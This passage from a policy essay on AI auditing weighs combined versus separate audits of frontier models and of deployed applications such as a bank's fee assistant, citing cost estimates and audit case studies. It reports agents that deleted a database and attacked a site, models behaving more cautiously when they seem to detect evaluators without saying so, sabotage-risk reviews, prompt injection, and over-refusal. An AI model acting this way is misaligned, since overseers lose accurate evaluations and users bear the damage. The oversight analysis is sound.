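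The two auditors would do better to share a check of the model's identity. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. Without this check, the model's auditor can't say that her findings apply to the public product, and the bank's auditor can't use them.

Sharing auditors would also help, up to a point. Someone who is good at jailbreaks will probably be good at prompt injection. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that he had audited around 30 AI companies. By his standard, a single team for both audits would need virologists as well as people who know banking rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest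 that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors with different skills. The lead auditor would then have to trust specialists whose work she couldn't fully check.

Agents that exceed their instructions are a stronger argument for a common regime. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database and the agents that attacked Hugging Face both had technical access that let them go beyond their task. Brundage and colleagues class both the deletion of important files and the loss of control over a model as unintended behaviour. An auditor can look for either by reviewing what agents did in difficult tasks and checking what their permissions allowed. If one regime covered only misuse and another only the quality of a product's answers, unauthorised actions might fall outside both. This argument applies mainly to agents, because an assistant that can only read a fee schedule has few ways to exceed its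 instructions.

Sharing audits instead of duplicating them could save a very large amount of money. A developer that puts out a major release every 110 days makes about 3.3 a year, and level 1 audits of all of them would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million a year. If 10,000 businesses used the developer's models and split that cost, each would pay $100 to $200 a year. If every business commissioned the same audits separately, the total would be $10 billion to $20 billion a year.

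No such saving is possible for the products, because an audit of one company's assistant can't replace an audit of another's. At the $50,000 assumed earlier for an audit of the bank's assistant, 10,000 application audits would cost $500 million. The calculation supports auditing each model once and letting deployers rely on the result, but they could do that under two separate regimes as long as the model's auditor writes a report they can use.

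### Why the two audits might need separate rules

Audits differ in what they examine and in how quickly their findings become outdated. Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of internal audit at frontier developers. They expect audits of a model's behaviour to cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest, because models and jailbreaks change quickly. They expect audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, to last longer, and audits of who makes decisions to last longest. A single annual audit would be too infrequent for the model and perhaps unnecessarily frequent for the board's procedures. One regime could solve this by setting a different timetable for each part.

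Another difference is that an auditor of catastrophic misuse looks for the worst case, while the bank's auditor estimates an ordinary error rate. Combining the two results in one score would be a mistake. A model that scored 100 for accurate answers and 40 for resistance to misuse would average 70, the same as a model that scored 70 for both, but the first might be far more dangerous. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the two results separately in one document.

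The two kinds of audit are harder to reconcile on secrecy. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of every application audit published, since publicity gives companies a reason to fix their products and helps regulators act. Stein and colleagues warn that detailed results of adversarial tests can show people how to misuse a model, and could get into the training data of later models, which would spoil the tests. A single regime would need two sets of publication rules. With only one set, officials might withhold harmless error rates along with jailbreaks, or publish too little about either to be useful.

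Developers would pay for audits of their models and deployers for audits of their products, unless governments paid for either. One firm could audit both a developer and hundreds of its customers, and it might hesitate to criticise the developer's model if that would undermine certificates it had already sold to the customers. Using separate firms would reduce this conflict, but someone would have to make sure they exchanged information.

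Another concern is that a single regime would neglect one of the risks. An auditor with a fixed budget might spend it on biological weapons because a mistake there could be disastrous, or on wrong answers because they are easy to find and count. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors can end up focusing on whatever is easiest to inspect. Policy can also shift attention away from a risk, as when the UK institute decided to stop focusing on bias. But separate regimes do not guarantee attention to both risks either, since legislators can delay one regime and enforce the other, as the EU has done. Requiring a minimum amount of work on each risk would offer more protection than choosing a particular number of regimes.

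The arguments for separation therefore support different tests, timetables, publication rules and perhaps auditors, but not keeping the results apart. A workable regime could have two kinds of audit, both covering unauthorised actions, under common rules on independence, version numbers and incident reports.

### How audits of applications have worked

In its Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025), Singapore tested whether companies could audit AI applications. The government-backed AI Verify Foundation and the regulator IMDA paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The products included tools for hospitals and banks. The organisers' main lessons were practical. Participants had to work out which risks mattered for each product, and they rarely had suitable test data ready. Testing only the final output was sometimes not enough, so testers also had to examine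 intermediate steps. They often used another AI model to mark the answers, which required skill and human checking.

These findings apply well to the bank, because nobody has a ready-made set of questions about its fees, and a wrong answer could come from failing to find the right document or from misinterpreting it. In July 2025, the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers agents and risks such as prompt injection. But the pilot's participants had volunteered, and there was no common pass mark. The pilot showed that outside testing of applications is feasible, but not how much harm such testing prevents or whether reluctant companies would cooperate.

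Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A common rule of thumb is that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination.

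*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish.

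Enforcement also appears to have been weak. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but in a December 2025 review of the same companies, the New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases. Because so few bias audits became public, the law's record provides little evidence about whether they reduce bias. But it does show that a regime can fail before any auditor starts work if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and officials rarely check.

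Medical devices have a stronger regime, in which manufacturers need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration before sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them, about 6 per cent, to 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

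The early recalls suggest that some faults were present, or easy to find, when the agency authorised the devices. But a recall can be a software correction as well as a withdrawal, and some of the faults may have had nothing to do with the AI. Recalls also show that the second half of the regime works to some extent, since someone noticed the fault, had a duty to report it and corrected the device. There is no comparable system for a bank's fee assistant, so if a pre-launch audit misses an error, the bank has to find and correct it by itself.

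These three records concern ordinary errors. No similar record exists for compulsory audits of catastrophic misuse, because governments have only begun to require them.

### Who can audit frontier developers

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the access to a model that any customer could buy. A few received earlier or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts. Developers took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Evaluators focused on models and paid much less attention to how companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits.

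On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

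Critics doubt that this would work as promised. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to talk to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects commercial and political interests to influence what the company removes from the report. Rotating auditors could partly prevent them from growing too close to staff, and a third party could partly guard against unjustified deletions by reviewing each one against the full report.

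Evaluators still have little time. SecureBio had less than three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, which is within the range for level 1 but far short of the months that level 2 requires. Evaluators' funding also remains a problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has even fewer possible clients, so an evaluator that loses one may lose much of its income. A developer that dislikes a report can also choose another evaluator next time. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

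Desai identifies a shortage of people with both technical and assurance skills. Technical evaluators understand models and attacks, and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background alone qualifies a person to assess everything. She also warns that if assessments are too expensive, smaller companies will go without them.

Even an independent, well-funded auditor may not see how the model usually behaves. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who appears to be asking, and that they gave employees of AI companies more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length. The differences were small on average, according to Krywko, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have identified the person. An evaluator who works inside a developer could therefore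 get more careful answers than the public does. The bank's auditor can reduce this problem by testing through ordinary customer accounts.

### What the developer's auditor could pass to the bank

Suppose an independent auditor has examined the model behind the bank's assistant. She can't give the bank her working jailbreaks, and the bank doesn't need them. Other findings would save the bank work or show it where to look for problems.

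| Subject | What the model's auditor could report | What the bank must still test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fees | How often the model invents an answer that a document does not contain, and how much rewording changes its answers | Accuracy with the bank's own fee schedule and its customers' questions |
| Leaks | Whether the model reveals personal data that it memorised in training | Whether one customer can get another's balance through the account tool |
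| Prompt injection | How often standard attacks succeed, and in how many attempts | Attacks through payment references on the finished assistant |
| Refusals | How often the model refuses harmless financial questions, by language | How many more refusals the bank's own filter causes |
| Unauthorised actions | How often the model exceeded its limits in tests with tools | What the assistant's permissions would let it do |
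| Catastrophic misuse | Her conclusion, its assurance level and its date | Only that the bank uses the audited version with its safeguards on |

The bank can use the auditor's findings to choose a model and its own tests to decide whether its assistant is ready. If one model invents missing figures in 2 per cent of tests and another in 10 per cent, the first is probably the better choice. But neither number is an error rate for the assistant, which will rarely encounter a missing figure if the fee schedule covers nearly every question.

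Information should also go from the bank to the developer. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a reply to questions from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, agrees that financial institutions face risks from dependence on outside suppliers and from AI systems that behave alike. Suppose 40 banks use the same model and it misreads the same kind of overdraft rule at all of them. Each bank sees a few complaints and may blame its own instructions to the model. Only the developer, or a regulator that receives reports from all the banks, is likely to notice that the fault is in the model.

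The findings the bank relies on also need an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assumptions and to become invalid when they no longer hold. The bank's contract could require the developer to announce changes to the model, its classifiers or its default instructions. After each announcement, the bank could rerun its 500 fee questions and its injection tests before moving customers to the new version. If the developer can't promise notice, the bank could run a smaller set of questions every night and check for sudden changes in the answers.
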